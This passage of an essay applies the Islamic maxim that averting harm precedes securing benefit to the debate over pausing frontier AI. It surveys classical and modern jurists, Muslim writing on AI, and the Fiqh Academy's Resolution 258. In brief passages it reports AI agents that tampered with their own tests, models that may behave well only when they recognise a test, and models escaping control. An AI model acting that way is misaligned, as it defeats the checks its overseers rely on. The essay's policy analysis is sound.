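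A jurist would need a case like the middle row of the table to settle the matter, one in which the benefit is clearly greater and the law still forbids the act. In al-Burnu's examples, the benefit is not clearly greater. A homeowner may not open a window that overlooks the rooms of his neighbor's women, and merchants may not sell wine or drugs, however profitable the trade. Someone who gave harm no extra weight could reach the same verdicts by judging the harm greater.

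Another argument appeals to reason, claiming that any sensible person would rather escape a harm than gain a benefit. The Shi'i jurist al-Na'ini (d. 1936) replied that this is often false, since nobody would forbid a man to trespass in order to save someone from drowning. He added that even when harm and benefit are equal, no one has proved that averting the harm comes first, and reasonable people do not clearly behave as if it did. Vaezi, who reports this reply, finds it unanswerable as an objection to a universal rule. If al-Na'ini is right, reason alone does not support using the maxim even as a tie-breaker.

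### What the Qur'anic evidence can show

In *Tabyin-i dalalat-ha-yi Qur'ani* (2025), Abolghasem Dastourani, a seminary teacher in Mashhad, collects at least twenty verses that scholars cite for the maxim. They come from twelve suras (chapters), and seven of the verses are from the second sura. He lists the premises behind each argument. Most of the arguments assume that God's rulings track benefits and harms, that the case in the verse contains both, and that its lesson extends to other cases.

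Some of the arguments depend on many more assumptions. In Qur'an 18:71–82, Moses travels with a teacher, traditionally named Khidr, who damages a boat so that a king will not seize it. To draw a legal rule from this, a jurist must accept that stories can be a source of law, that Khidr's conduct is a model and that rules from before Islam still apply. Qur'an 5:76 mentions harm before benefit, and those who cite it must assume that word order shows legal priority.

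Qur'an 2:30, which is cited in support of the maxim, is at least as good evidence against a veto as for one, and may be better. When God announces in the verse that he will place a deputy on earth, the angels ask why he would choose someone who will spread corruption and shed blood. Those who cite the verse take the angels to be reasoning that averting harm comes first, and they infer that God approves of this principle because he does not reject it. But God created human beings despite the bloodshed, and Dastourani notes that on this account a higher wisdom can override the principle.

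Other verses show people giving something up to prevent harm, but they do not present a clear case where the harm and benefit are equal. In Qur'an 2:104, believers must stop using a word that the Prophet's opponents had turned into an insult. They lose almost nothing, because the verse supplies another word with the same meaning. Qur'an 48:25 concerns the truce of Hudaybiyya, when the Muslims turned back from Mecca without completing their pilgrimage. Fighting their way in could have killed believers living there unrecognized. They put off a religious benefit to save lives. This supports waiting, but it does not show what to do if the benefit would be lost for good.

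Like al-Subki, Dastourani applies the maxim only when harm and benefit are equal. He adds that even if someone disproved the maxim, Sunni and Shi'i jurists would still let the stronger side prevail. His collection therefore supports the general duty to avert serious harm more than it supports giving harm extra weight.

### Ibn Taymiyya's opposite ranking

In a passage al-Raysuni quotes, Ibn Taymiyya holds that doing what God commands is, as a class, greater than avoiding what God forbids, and that neglecting a command is worse than doing something forbidden. In his view, people are rewarded more for carrying out their duties than for avoiding sins, and punished more for neglecting their duties than for committing sins. He gives twenty-two arguments for this ranking.

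One idea he argued against was that piety consists mainly in avoiding sin. He cited Qur'an 2:177, which describes the pious chiefly by what they do: they believe, give money to the needy, pray, keep their promises and endure hardship. He and his pupil Ibn Qayyim also compared obeying commands to eating food, and avoiding what is forbidden to dieting and taking medicine. A sick person may need medicine urgently, but everyone needs food to stay alive.

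Fakhr al-Din al-Razi had already argued similarly that if the law's main purpose were to have people refrain from things, God need not have created anyone, since nobody did wrong before creation. Al-Raysuni concludes that securing benefits is the law's basic aim and averting harms is secondary to it. He wants Islamic movements to spend at most a quarter of their effort on fighting evils and the rest on building something useful.

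These arguments count against the view that the law is mostly about avoidance. They are less useful for making a particular choice, because avoiding harm can come first in a given case without being the law's main purpose. A driver's purpose is to reach her destination, but she should still brake when a child runs into the road.

Ibn Taymiyya compared classes of acts and did not infer that every duty outranks every prohibition. He also wrote a chapter on conflicts between good and evil actions, which Al Haj (2025) translates and annotates in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*. Al Haj writes in the preface that consequences matter in the law when duties conflict, but that this does not make the law "a cold utilitarian calculus". Al-Raysuni likewise concedes that some harms are grave enough to come first, even if people lose benefits they can do without.

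Ibn Taymiyya's thesis is also about what God commands, and many benefits are merely permitted. Feeding a hungry family can be a duty, but opening a second shop to make a merchant richer is not. If he is right, a jurist has a reason to favor a duty when it ties with a prohibition, which reverses the tie-breaker, but no such reason to favor the merchant's profit.

### Whether losing a benefit is itself a harm

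A more damaging objection extends the reasoning about the friend who lies to reconcile two brothers. If losing any benefit is a harm, then every conflict between a harm and a benefit is a conflict between two harms, and the maxim never applies.

The Shi'i jurist Mirza-yi Qummi (d. 1816) made a limited version of the objection. As Vaezi explains, Qummi accepted that avoiding a forbidden act comes before performing a recommended one, or a duty that can be fulfilled another way. But suppose a man can pray only on unlawfully seized land, and the time for prayer is running out. Praying there may be a sin, but missing an obligatory prayer is also a harm. Qummi thought the maxim did not apply to such a case, because both choices involve harm.

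Al-Ansari also argued that if neglecting a duty meant only losing a benefit, people could ignore every duty by saying they did not care for the rewards of paradise. He added that the smallest forbidden act would then be worse than neglecting the greatest duty, although jurists count neglecting prayer among the gravest sins.

Muhammad Kazim al-Khurasani (d. 1911) replied that the benefit of a duty lies in performing it, and that neglecting it does not create a separate harm. Otherwise each duty would be two duties, with two rewards for obedience and two punishments for neglect, which nobody believes. This is a fair point about how God rewards and punishes people, but neglect still has worldly effects. The contemporary jurist Makarem Shirazi gives the example that poor people go hungry when rich people do not pay *zakat*, the obligatory alms.

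Vaezi tries to save the distinction by looking at what each rule is directly about. On this view, a duty exists to produce a benefit, and any harm from neglecting it is only an indirect implication. But calling the harm indirect doesn't reduce a hungry person's suffering.

The Tunisian jurist Ibn 'Ashur (d. 1973) offers a better reply in his remarks on the hadith against inflicting harm. Zeghli quotes his view that cutting off a benefit someone already has is a harm, while withholding one that has not yet reached him is not. By this standard, a farmer harms his neighbor if he diverts the stream that waters the neighbor's field, but not if he declines to dig a new channel that would let the neighbor plant a second field.

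The distinction keeps the maxim from becoming empty, though it does not cover every case. The maxim is about averting harm, and a person can avert a harm he did not cause. If the neighbor's family is starving, digging the channel would relieve an existing harm, even though they have never had the water. A jurist can therefore count relief from hunger or disease as averting harm, and extra comfort for people who already live well as a benefit. With frontier AI, a hoped-for cure would count as averting harm, but a further rise in the income of rich households would count as a benefit. The maxim puts averting harm ahead of such benefits, but where both options involve serious harm, the jurist has to compare the harms.

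### Whether ties ever happen

The tie-breaker reading also has a problem, because a rule for ties never decides anything if harm and benefit are never exactly equal. Jabir and 'Aql suspected that most apparent ties come from a lack of information.

Al-Maqqari puts averting harm first when it is not *apparent* that the benefit is weightier. This wording suggests that the rule applies whenever the jurist cannot tell, as often happens, whatever the true amounts may be. It also puts the burden on the person who wants to act to show that the benefit is greater.

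But the more uncertain the estimates, the more the tie-breaker behaves like extra weight. If a jurist treats a harm of 80 as comparable to a benefit of 100, she refuses that benefit whenever the harm is 80 or more, which is almost the same as setting k at 1.25. If she can tell the two apart only when the benefit is twice the harm, she refuses whenever the harm is 50 or more, as she would with k at 2.

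The readings again give different answers when the evidence improves. Suppose a study establishes that the harm is 60 and the benefit 100. A jurist who refused only because she could not tell which was larger should now allow the act. One who believes that harm counts double should still refuse, because doubling raises the harm to 120. Anyone who invokes the maxim against a new technology should therefore say whether better evidence of a modest net benefit would change their mind.

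Jurists who have found a tie still disagree, as Ibn 'Abd al-Salam and al-Subki did, about whether people may choose freely or must refrain. Vaezi gives the example of a medicine for which no test favors taking it or leaving it. He considers leaving it better, though not obligatory, because refraining is permitted under both views. This reasoning works only if refraining is no worse than acting, so it fails for a patient who will die without the medicine.

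The priority may be no more than a recommendation. Dastourani records that some jurists consider it binding and others merely preferable. On another view, it is preferable when only private interests are at stake and binding when public interests are. A man might then take a medicine whose harm and benefit were equal, but an official should not give it to a whole town.

### Vaezi's four readings

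Vaezi thinks the maxim's wording has hidden a more basic disagreement. Jurists often write *manfa'a* (material gain) where one would expect *maslaha*, and sometimes treat *mafsada* as if it meant *darar* (loss or injury). He separates the terms and asks for each pair whether averting the bad always takes priority over securing the good.

Avoiding a loss does not always take priority over securing a gain. Merchants accept that some of their goods will spoil or fall in price, and nobody tells them to give up large profits to avoid small losses. Nor does avoiding a loss always take priority over securing a *maslaha*. A person whose health would suffer from fasting should not fast, but the law can require people to fight despite the risk of injury and death.

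Jurists usually debate the pairing of *mafsada* with *maslaha*, and here too Vaezi finds that averting harm comes first only in some cases. He proposes identifying these cases by how binding the rule is on each side, what kind of duty is involved, and how probable and important the harm and benefit are. Avoiding a forbidden act comes before doing a merely recommended one, however great the reward, and before a duty that a person can perform later or in another way. When the duty is strict and urgent, which comes first depends on probability and importance. For example, a man normally may not touch a woman outside his family, but he should do so to save her from drowning.

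Al-Khurasani would have confined the maxim to established harms and benefits, leaving out merely possible ones. Vaezi disagrees, since someone with good reason to suspect cancer may sensibly spend a lot of money to find out. A high probability of something minor may prevail in one case and a low probability of something grave in another, but he leaves the question of how to weigh probability against importance to later research.

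Vaezi thinks the maxim can be a general rule only when *mafsada*, which here means an act that the law forbids or dislikes, conflicts with material gain. In that case, people should give up the gain. His main evidence is a story about Zayn al-'Abidin, the fourth imam of the Shi'a. A woman he had divorced falsely claimed that he still owed her a marriage payment, and the governor of Medina told him to swear an oath or pay. He could have sworn truthfully, but he paid her four hundred dinars out of reverence for God's name. Vaezi reasons that if the imam gave up so much money to avoid a truthful oath, which is only disliked, people should certainly give up profit to avoid a forbidden act.

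This is close to a veto, since no amount of profit would justify the act. However, the man in the story gave up his own money, which does not show that he would have made others give up food or medicine. The rule also applies only to acts that are already unlawful or disliked. If a new technology is lawful by default, a jurist must show on other grounds that building it is wrong before Vaezi's rule can count against it.

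## The case that the maxim favors a pause

As of early December 2026, no jurist or fatwa council appears to have applied the maxim to a pause on frontier AI. Several Muslim authors apply it to particular uses of AI, and others want limits on AI for other religious reasons. Their premises, together with the jurists' tests for weighing harm, can support a serious argument for a pause, but these authors have not made it and some might reject it.

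### How Muslim authors apply the maxim to AI

In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment of the maxim as it applies to AI. They hold that when a useful AI application carries a significant risk, preventing the harm comes first, even if people lose the benefits. Their example is a system that could improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content. Taken literally, this is the veto reading, since a significant risk would rule out the system however much the children learned from it.

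Elsewhere they treat the Qur'an's verse on wine and gambling as a model for comparing benefits with harms. They also discuss facial recognition, which may help the police find missing children but helps governments persecute minorities. They ask scholars to work out whether banning it or allowing it would do less harm. That comparison would be pointless if a significant risk were enough to forbid a technology. In practice they seem to apply a rule milder than a veto, though they do not specify what it is.

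AbuTaleb and colleagues' main example is whether AI may issue fatwas. The benefits they list are guidance for Muslims who live far from any scholar, quicker searches of legal texts, and consistent answers on settled matters. The harms they list are that AI systems misjudge the context of a question, lack spiritual insight, absorb biases from mostly Western data, and weaken the authority of trained scholars. They class wider access to fatwas as an improvement, the lowest of the three ranks, because a delayed fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith. False guidance, however, threatens religion, which they regard as the most important of the five necessities. They conclude that AI must not issue fatwas by itself, but that it may help scholars with research and teach settled rulings with clear warnings.

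The maxim adds little to this argument. AbuTaleb and colleagues judge the harm to be far greater than the benefit, and they point out that scholars can secure much of the benefit safely by using AI as a research assistant. A jurist who gave harm no priority could accept every step. Their ranking of the benefit is also questionable. They acknowledge that many Muslims in minority regions would in practice have no guidance without AI, and access looks more like a need for a convert who has nobody to ask how to pray.

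AbuTaleb and colleagues conclude with a broader principle that where harm is "credible and far-reaching", restraint is necessary and outweighs any speculative benefit. They apply it to every deployment of AI. This principle strongly supports the case for a pause, but they do not call for one. They think Muslims should ask how to engage with AI and on whose terms, not whether to engage, and they want Muslim societies to train large AI models of their own. Their publisher, Yaqeen Institute, likewise holds that AI is not going away and that Muslims suffered from engaging late with social media.

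Raquib, Channa, Zubair and Qadir (2022), cited in Amaliah's *Muslims and the Machine* (2026), had already connected the maxim with AI. They list the points that participants agreed on at a conference on Islamic ethics and AI in Lahore in December 2021. One is that when people enter a new domain that may bring both benefit and harm, warding off harm has priority over potential benefits. The same point gives certain or highly probable harms and benefits priority over merely posited ones. Someone who favors a pause can quote the first part, but an opponent can quote the second, since extinction is a harm that nobody has yet observed.

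Raquib and colleagues apply these ideas to medical diagnosis. They class the speed of an AI diagnosis as an improvement and the danger of a wrong one as a threat to life. They therefore conclude that hospitals should avoid using AI merely to work faster if it would endanger patients significantly more than a human doctor would. The comparison with a human doctor is sensible because it counts only the extra danger from AI. But they undervalue speed, which can save the life of a patient with a fast-moving infection.

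Raquib and colleagues also observe that the effects of AI are often hard to foresee, widespread and impossible to undo, so people cannot wait for them to appear before judging the technology. This observation is more useful to the case for a pause, but they infer from it only that designers must think carefully in advance, not that they must stop.

The maxim also comes up in everyday disputes. In an Amaliah article, a writer explains that she withdrew from an event because the organizers had advertised it with an AI-generated picture of her that looked like somebody else, and she cites the maxim to show that she was not overreacting. She also considers the claim that AI is inevitable a sales pitch, and insists that people can choose whether, when and how to use it. Anyone who defends a pause must also assume that people have a choice, because they can have a duty to stop only if stopping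 is possible.

Official bodies have focused on responsible use. Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a Cairo charter on AI in fatwa-giving. Al Bayan reported in July 2026 that the Muslim Council of Elders, an international body of scholars, discussed a responsible future for AI at a session in Geneva. *Faith & Technology* reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which serves the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, has set six conditions for AI. The National's opinion article *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) proposes an AI fatwa council but expresses concern that Muslims are already falling behind.

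### Muslim arguments for limits that do not use the maxim

The clearest Muslim support for restricting stronger AI is *Humility or Hubris* (2026), a Canadian Muslim Journal editorial published on 29 November. It backs a call by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, for global limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in every area. *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar appeal. The editorial mentions Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction if development continues unchecked, but most of its argument is theological.

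The editors first object that enthusiasts describe superintelligence as all-knowing and all-powerful, which conflicts with *tawhid*, the oneness of God. The promise that technology will defeat death reminds them of Satan tempting Adam with a tree of immortality. They also reject the idea that faster machines make people obsolete, because they hold that human dignity comes from moral responsibility and the spirit God breathed into people. In the Qur'an, Satan fell because he thought himself better than Adam. Finally, they warn that people who think they need nobody overstep every limit, and see a parallel in AI agents that tampered with their own tests in the summer of 2026.

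The objections about *tawhid* and dignity concern what people believe about AI. They would not apply to a company whose engineers were devout and made no grand claims about AI, although its models might be just as dangerous as another company's. The maxim would apply to both companies equally, because it concerns an act's effects. The *Canadian Muslim Journal* discusses effects, including benefits in health care and education, but does not weigh the benefits against the danger.

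Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, draws on two Qur'anic stories about Moses. In one, Pharaoh's sorcerers made ropes and staffs look like living snakes, and Chaudhary compares them to engineers who make lifeless programs seem alive. In the other, the Israelites melted down their gold to make a calf, which they worshipped because it seemed to low. He compares this to companies turning humanity's art and writing into training data for models that people then revere. He concludes that individuals and communities must be able to say no to AI without being disadvantaged.

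A right to refuse AI would not amount to a pause, because other people could go on building and using it. But someone who refuses every AI product is no safer if a model built on another continent escapes human control. Refusing would protect people from that danger only if developers stopped, or at least obtained some form of public consent, and Chaudhary does not take the argument that far.

Others raise the danger of extinction more directly. In Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, a Moroccan-American professor emeritus argues that the creators of AI intend it to replace humanity, and invites Muslim scholars to decide whether AI is *haram* (forbidden). Much of the evidence comes from remarks by futurists and entrepreneurs, which do not establish what most developers intend. Olaniyi, a Nigerian engineering graduate writing for the Ahmadi community's newspaper *Al Hakam* in early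 2025, quotes the Qur'an's command not to cast yourselves into ruin with your own hands. He compares AI with the Manhattan Project, but he asks for regulation and a ban on AI in warfare, not a pause.

That verse (2:195) is in one respect a better text for opponents of frontier AI than the ones jurists cite for the maxim, because it forbids self-destruction without mentioning any benefit that might excuse it. However, it begins with a command to spend in God's cause, so the prohibition may originally have been narrower. The verse also does not show that building stronger AI amounts to self-destruction.

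### A reconstructed argument for a pause

The following argument is a reconstruction. It joins premises from these authors to the tests of rank, reach, duration and likelihood.

1. Building AI more capable than today's carries a credible risk of human extinction.
2. Extinction would destroy all five necessities for everyone.
3. Nobody could reverse extinction, whereas most of the benefits of stronger AI could still come after a delay.
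4. The risk falls on billions of people who never accepted it.
5. Many of the benefits are needs or improvements, not necessities.
6. Therefore the harm of going ahead now is greater than the harm of waiting, and developers should pause.

The argument fails unless the risk of extinction is credible, even if its other premises hold, because jurists do not base rulings on fears with too little evidence behind them.

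#### Extinction and the five necessities

Most harms that jurists discuss damage one or two of the necessities, as theft damages property and drink damages the intellect. Human extinction would end every human life, and with it all human thought, every family line and all ownership. It would also end religion as something people practice on earth.

In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) argues similarly, but without religious premises, that other efforts to make society resilient are worth nothing if humanity dies out. Within Islamic law, the nearest precedent is al-Ghazali's distinction between saving a larger number of people and saving the whole Muslim community. If the survival of one religious community is a special kind of interest, the survival of humanity, which includes that community, should be too.

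A believer may object that extinction would not destroy what matters most. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam held that nothing in this world compares with the rewards and punishments of the next, and people who died in an AI catastrophe would still receive theirs. But so would the victims of any killing, and jurists still rank life among the necessities. Extinction would also prevent future people from living, believing and earning any reward.

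Another objection is that many Muslims expect the end of the world to follow events that the Prophet foretold, so some may doubt that AI could kill everyone before then. That belief may lower their estimate of the risk of extinction, but it does not rule out the deaths of most people. Even a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would be a vast harm to life, intellect, lineage and property. Muslims also do not usually treat beliefs about how history will end as permission to take fewer precautions.

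#### Why irreversibility favors waiting

The argument for a pause has the same structure as Jabir and 'Aql's case of the man who breaks off his prayer to save a life. Developers who wait can still build stronger AI later if it turns out to be safe, but they can't undo the decision to go ahead if it kills everyone.

To make the point more exact, suppose the benefits of stronger AI are worth 100, and a pause would lose a tenth of them. Suppose also that stronger AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, a harm of 1,000, and that research during the pause would reveal whether it would. These numbers are invented, and 1,000 is probably far too low for extinction.

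If developers go ahead now, they have a 95 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000, for an average gain of 45. If they wait, they build the AI only if it is safe, so they have a 95 percent chance of gaining 90 and otherwise gain nothing, for an average gain of 85.5. Waiting is better, even though going ahead now is better than never building stronger AI.

More generally, let *B* be the benefit, *H* the harm, *p* the probability of the harm and *d* the share of the benefit that a delay would lose. Waiting is better when

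*pH* > (1 − *p*)*dB*.

With the numbers above, this is true whenever *H* is more than 190. The right-hand side includes only the relevant loss, which is the benefit people would miss by getting advanced AI later, although critics of a pause often list everything that AI might achieve.

The calculation assumes that people learn something during the pause. If they learned nothing, they would face the same 5 percent risk afterward with only 90 to gain, and the average would fall from 45 to 35.5. A pause therefore needs a purpose, such as testing ways to control stronger models, and a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

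Some of the losses from waiting are also permanent. If stronger AI would have produced a cancer drug five years sooner, patients who die during those five years will never benefit from it, even though humanity as a whole still can. An honest advocate of a pause has to include those deaths in *d* and argue that the danger is still greater.

The length of the pause also matters, because the losses from a pause grow with time, like the harm of a truce in Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's rules, while the research it makes possible may yield less each year. The argument supports waiting as long as people are learning enough to justify the losses, and it supports a permanent ban only if they find that nobody can make stronger AI safe.

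#### People who did not accept the risk

A company that builds frontier AI may risk the lives of people who have no share in it and no say in its decisions, whereas a merchant who went to sea for profit risked his own life. The closest comparison is the sinking ship, where each passenger's equal right to life rules out throwing anyone overboard.

The comparison is imperfect because throwing a man overboard kills him for certain, whereas building a model imposes a chance of death, and people routinely impose small risks on one another. Raquib and colleagues state a stricter rule, that a person may not pursue an individual benefit if doing so has even a probability of harming others. Taken literally, this would forbid driving to the shops, since any drive could injure someone. The rule is more plausible for risks that are grave, unusual and hard for others to avoid, and a risk of extinction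 would be all three.

Islamic rules of liability offer some further support. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare AI developers with doctors and cite a hadith that makes a person who practices medicine without known competence liable for the harm he does. They hold developers responsible for foreseeable harm, particularly when they deploy immature systems in high-risk settings for speed or profit. They do not apply this to extinction, but an advocate of a pause can extend their reasoning to it. Liability normally makes the person who did the harm compensate the victim or the victim's heirs. After extinction there would be no heirs, courts or developers, so the law could protect people only by preventing the harm.

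Lack of consent also counts against a pause. Patients waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait longer, and a government that stopped AI development would make that decision for them. The premise is therefore stronger against private companies than against public authorities. Governments regularly decide how much risk the public will bear, for example when they approve a dam above a town. A company has no such authority over people in other countries, even if its products might also help them.

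#### The rank of the benefits

Developers of frontier AI hope for gains that differ widely in rank. A treatment for a deadly disease protects life, one of the five necessities. Help with paperwork may meet a need, and a more entertaining chatbot is at best an improvement. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply this ranking to access to fatwas, and Raquib and colleagues apply it to the speed of diagnosis.

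This is the weakest premise in the reconstruction, and the argument should not rely heavily on it. Even if nine tenths of the benefits were conveniences, the remaining tenth might include medicines that save millions of lives. Relief from disease also counts as averting harm, so calling it a benefit does not make postponing it easier to justify.

The premise is more persuasive when limited to what a pause would delay, since existing systems would stay in use. The Canadian Muslim Journal editors praise the use of AI to catch diseases earlier, help newcomers overcome language barriers and free community workers from paperwork. Today's AI can already do much of this.

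Some medical research may not need stronger general-purpose models. Olaniyi reports Bengio's view that AI can make scientific discoveries without acting as an independent agent, with DeepMind's work on protein folding as the example. A pause that allowed such specialized tools would delay fewer cures. The argument depends heavily on how many cures would still need the strongest general models, which is uncertain.

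### Which premises need the maxim

Most of the argument does not need the maxim. The claim that extinction would destroy all five necessities concerns the harm's rank and reach, and the claim that nobody could reverse it concerns the harm's duration. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam gave harm no extra weight, but he used tests of this kind to decide whether the harm or the benefit was greater. If the risk is credible and these premises are true, he too could conclude that the harm of going ahead is greater and that people should avert it. The premise about consent rests on each person's right to life, which is separate from the maxim. The premise about the rank of the benefits only reduces their weight against the harm.

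The earlier calculation supports this. With harm and benefit weighted equally, waiting was better if the harm of extinction was greater than 190. If a jurist counted harm double, that threshold would fall to 95. The extra weight therefore changes the answer only if the harm of extinction is between 95 and 190, which is less than twice the size of the benefits. Few people who take the risk seriously would put it so low.

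The maxim matters more when the risk is small or the estimates are poor. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 2,000, the two thresholds would rise to about 20,000 and 10,000, and reasonable people might well disagree about whether extinction is worse than that. They might then regard the harm and the benefit as comparable, and the tie-breaker reading would favor a pause.

Al-Maqqari's version of the maxim may be the most useful to advocates of a pause, because it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to act. Applied to frontier AI, it would require companies to show that the benefits of going ahead now outweigh the danger, and wide disagreement among experts would count against the companies.

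Default permissibility seems to put the burden of proof on the critic instead. The two rules are compatible if they apply at different stages. The critic must first produce enough evidence to show that the danger is more than imagined. After that, if nobody can tell whether the harm or the benefit is greater, the developer should hold back under al-Maqqari's rule. This combination is also a reconstruction, and jurists who leave people free to choose in a tie would not accept its last step.

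A more serious difficulty for anyone relying on the maxim is that both options may lead to deaths. Some patients may die for lack of treatments if developers pause, and everyone may die if they continue. The jurist therefore has to choose the lesser harm, and the maxim does not identify it. An advocate of a pause can still argue that a small chance of extinction is worse than a delay in curing disease, but that argument depends on comparing the harms, not on putting the averting of harm before benefit.

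The veto reading would avoid this difficulty only by ignoring the harm that a pause may cause. AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest to a veto when they write that a significant risk is enough reason to forgo the benefits. But that standard would also rule out many present uses of AI, including some that they allow. A case for a pause is stronger if it does not depend on a rule that its supporters would routinely break.

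### Whether rules about acts can cover a field of research

Jurists usually apply the maxim to particular acts, such as opening a window onto a neighbor's rooms or selling wine. A critic may therefore object that they cannot use it against a whole field of research, whose thousands of projects differ in aims and effects. The law lets farmers grow grapes even though some of the crop becomes wine, and the critic would say it should likewise punish harmful uses of AI and leave research alone.

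AbuTaleb and colleagues give an example that helps the critic, though they use it for another purpose. When radio reached Arabia in the early twentieth century, some influential scholars feared that the disembodied voices were sorcery. King Abdulaziz ibn Saud arranged for reciters in Mecca to read the Qur'an over the air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away. The demonstration helped persuade them that people could use radio for good. A ban on the whole technology would have been a mistake, and the scholars wanted one partly because they were unfamiliar with radio.

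Frontier AI differs from the radio case in ways that favor caution. The scholars could test their fear by listening to one broadcast, and if it had gone badly, the king could have switched off the transmitter. A trial of a stronger AI model is less reassuring, because the model may behave well only because it recognizes the test, and a model that escapes control may be impossible to switch off. Much of the present concern also comes from people who built the technology and understand it well.

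The main reply to the critic is that a pause would stop only the training of models more capable than today's. Researchers could still study existing models, improve the ways people control them and use them in medicine. Training a more capable model is a particular act. An identifiable company decides to do it, pays for the computers and begins on a certain date. A jurist can judge that decision as she would judge a plan to build a factory beside a farm, without judging industry in general.

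The reply works for large training projects, but models can also become more capable when developers give them better tools, let them work for longer or combine many of them. A rule against training alone would miss these improvements, while a rule against every improvement would cover ordinary software work and begin to look like a ban on the field after all. Supporters of a pause would need to define which increases in capability pose the danger they fear.

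Some critics may accept limits on using stronger models but not on building them. AbuTaleb and colleagues state their own principle about credible and far-reaching harm in terms of deployment. But the Canadian Muslim Journal editors mention agents that misbehaved during testing. If a model can cause serious harm at that stage, a jurist who waits for its release may rule too late.

An advocate could also appeal to the principle of blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i'*), under which jurists may forbid a lawful act because it leads to harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply it to AI-issued fatwas and write that it can justify preventive limits even when the later harm is neither immediate nor certain. The principle answers the objection about research because it is meant for acts that are harmless in themselves. But it supports only a conditional pause, because under the rule al-Burnu records,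 such a ban is lifted when the benefit outweighs the harm. If developers could show that they had made stronger models safe enough to meet that condition, this argument for a pause would no longer hold.

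## The case for continued development under conditions

The most direct juristic support for continuing to build AI is an official ruling that treats it as lawful, with conditions. Other Muslim writers offer rules against excessive caution, and supporters can also argue that stopping would harm patients and leave Muslim societies dependent on foreign technology. Hardly any of these writers were considering a pause, so parts of this case, like the case for a pause, are a reconstruction.

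### Resolution 258

The ruling is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Academy's council adopted at a session in Doha in May 2025. It makes developing and using AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

1. The purpose of creating it, its use, its funding and its outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
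3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not involve threats to the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The council included development, so a company cannot argue that its duties begin only when it releases a model. This weakens the objection that jurists should judge how AI is used and not how it is researched.

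However, the council only permitted AI development and did not require it. A farmer who may grow grapes may also leave the field empty, and a company that may build AI may also stop. A government would need a reason to force the company to stop, but the resolution does not rule out such an order. Anyone who thinks a pause would be wrong must also show that people ought to build stronger AI, not merely that they may.

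The resolution contains nothing about a pause or catastrophic risk. The council notes only that AI has "potential harms", and it recommends further symposiums and a study of whether AI could have legal personality. The earlier resolutions it consulted, on matters such as smart contracts and praying behind an imam heard over the radio, suggest that it was thinking about ordinary uses. The omission therefore does not show that the council examined the danger of extinction and found it small.

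#### Bringing benefit and preventing harm

The council probably meant this condition to require that developers reduce harm as far as they can and that the benefit outweigh what remains. Hardly any useful AI system could meet a requirement to do no harm, and the Academy itself accepts that AI brings both benefits and harms. This reading is close to Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's procedure. The council mentions benefit and harm together and does not cite the maxim or give harm priority.

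Some benefits may not count in favor of continued development. Khattab (2013), an Egyptian professor of Islamic studies, writes in a paper on weighing benefits and harms (*fiqh al-muwazanat*) that a ruling must rest on a benefit to people generally, not to a ruler or another individual. To meet this condition, a company could point to better medicine but not to its own profits.

A frontier developer could probably meet this condition for a model that people have used for a year, since there would be a record of what it had done. For a model not yet trained, the developer can only forecast. The record of earlier models helps, but critics worry about the danger from abilities that those models lacked.

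#### Not threatening security

The condition on security is stricter because it does not weigh benefits against harms. Read literally, it would fail a model that gave an untrained person working instructions for a biological weapon, even if the model also designed vaccines. In effect the condition is a veto, but it applies only to threats to security.

The council must have meant serious threats that safeguards do not remove, because a rule against every conceivable threat would forbid telephones, which criminals use to plan attacks. A developer could then argue that its model refuses dangerous requests and its staff watch for misuse, so the remaining threat is slight.

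The developer needs reliable tests to show this. In *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, the law firm Gowling WLG explains that such tests are hard to come by because no single standard covers every situation and testers struggle to reproduce results when models and conditions keep changing. A company may therefore be unable to prove that its model is safe, and a critic may be unable to prove that it is dangerous.

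The answer in that case depends on how one reads "subject to". A supporter of development can cite the rule that doubt does not override certainty, which Shaham lists among the five leading legal maxims. On this argument, permissibility is the certain starting point, so a doubtful threat does not remove it. But the council's permission was conditional. If the law lets people drive on condition that they can see well, a man whose eyesight is untested cannot claim that permission just because nobody has proved him blind.

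The second reading seems closer to the text, though the council did not say who should check whether the conditions are met or what evidence would be enough. Until someone specifies this, each company or government judges for itself whether they are met.

### The Riyadh Charter

Before adopting the resolution, the council reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence. SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, and ICESCO, an intergovernmental organization for education, science and culture in Muslim countries, launched the charter in September 2024. According to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 ICESCO member countries approved it in March 2025.

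The Charter and the resolution are not independent endorsements. ICESCO (2025) reports that its director-general, Salim AlMalik, was rapporteur of the Academy's session on AI and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a conference of education ministers, states the aim as maximizing the benefits of AI and minimizing its risks. That is good advice when a developer can do both, for instance by removing a dangerous ability from a model without making it less useful. It gives no answer when the two conflict, since a company could minimize risk by building nothing or maximize benefit by building everything.

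Other principles in the paper favor caution. One, "precautionary prudence", means introducing AI carefully to avoid unintended harm. Another requires that people keep control of AI systems and that there be ways to compensate anyone the systems injure. The requirement of human control is the most relevant to catastrophe. A developer that does not know whether it could keep control of its next model cannot honestly claim to meet it.

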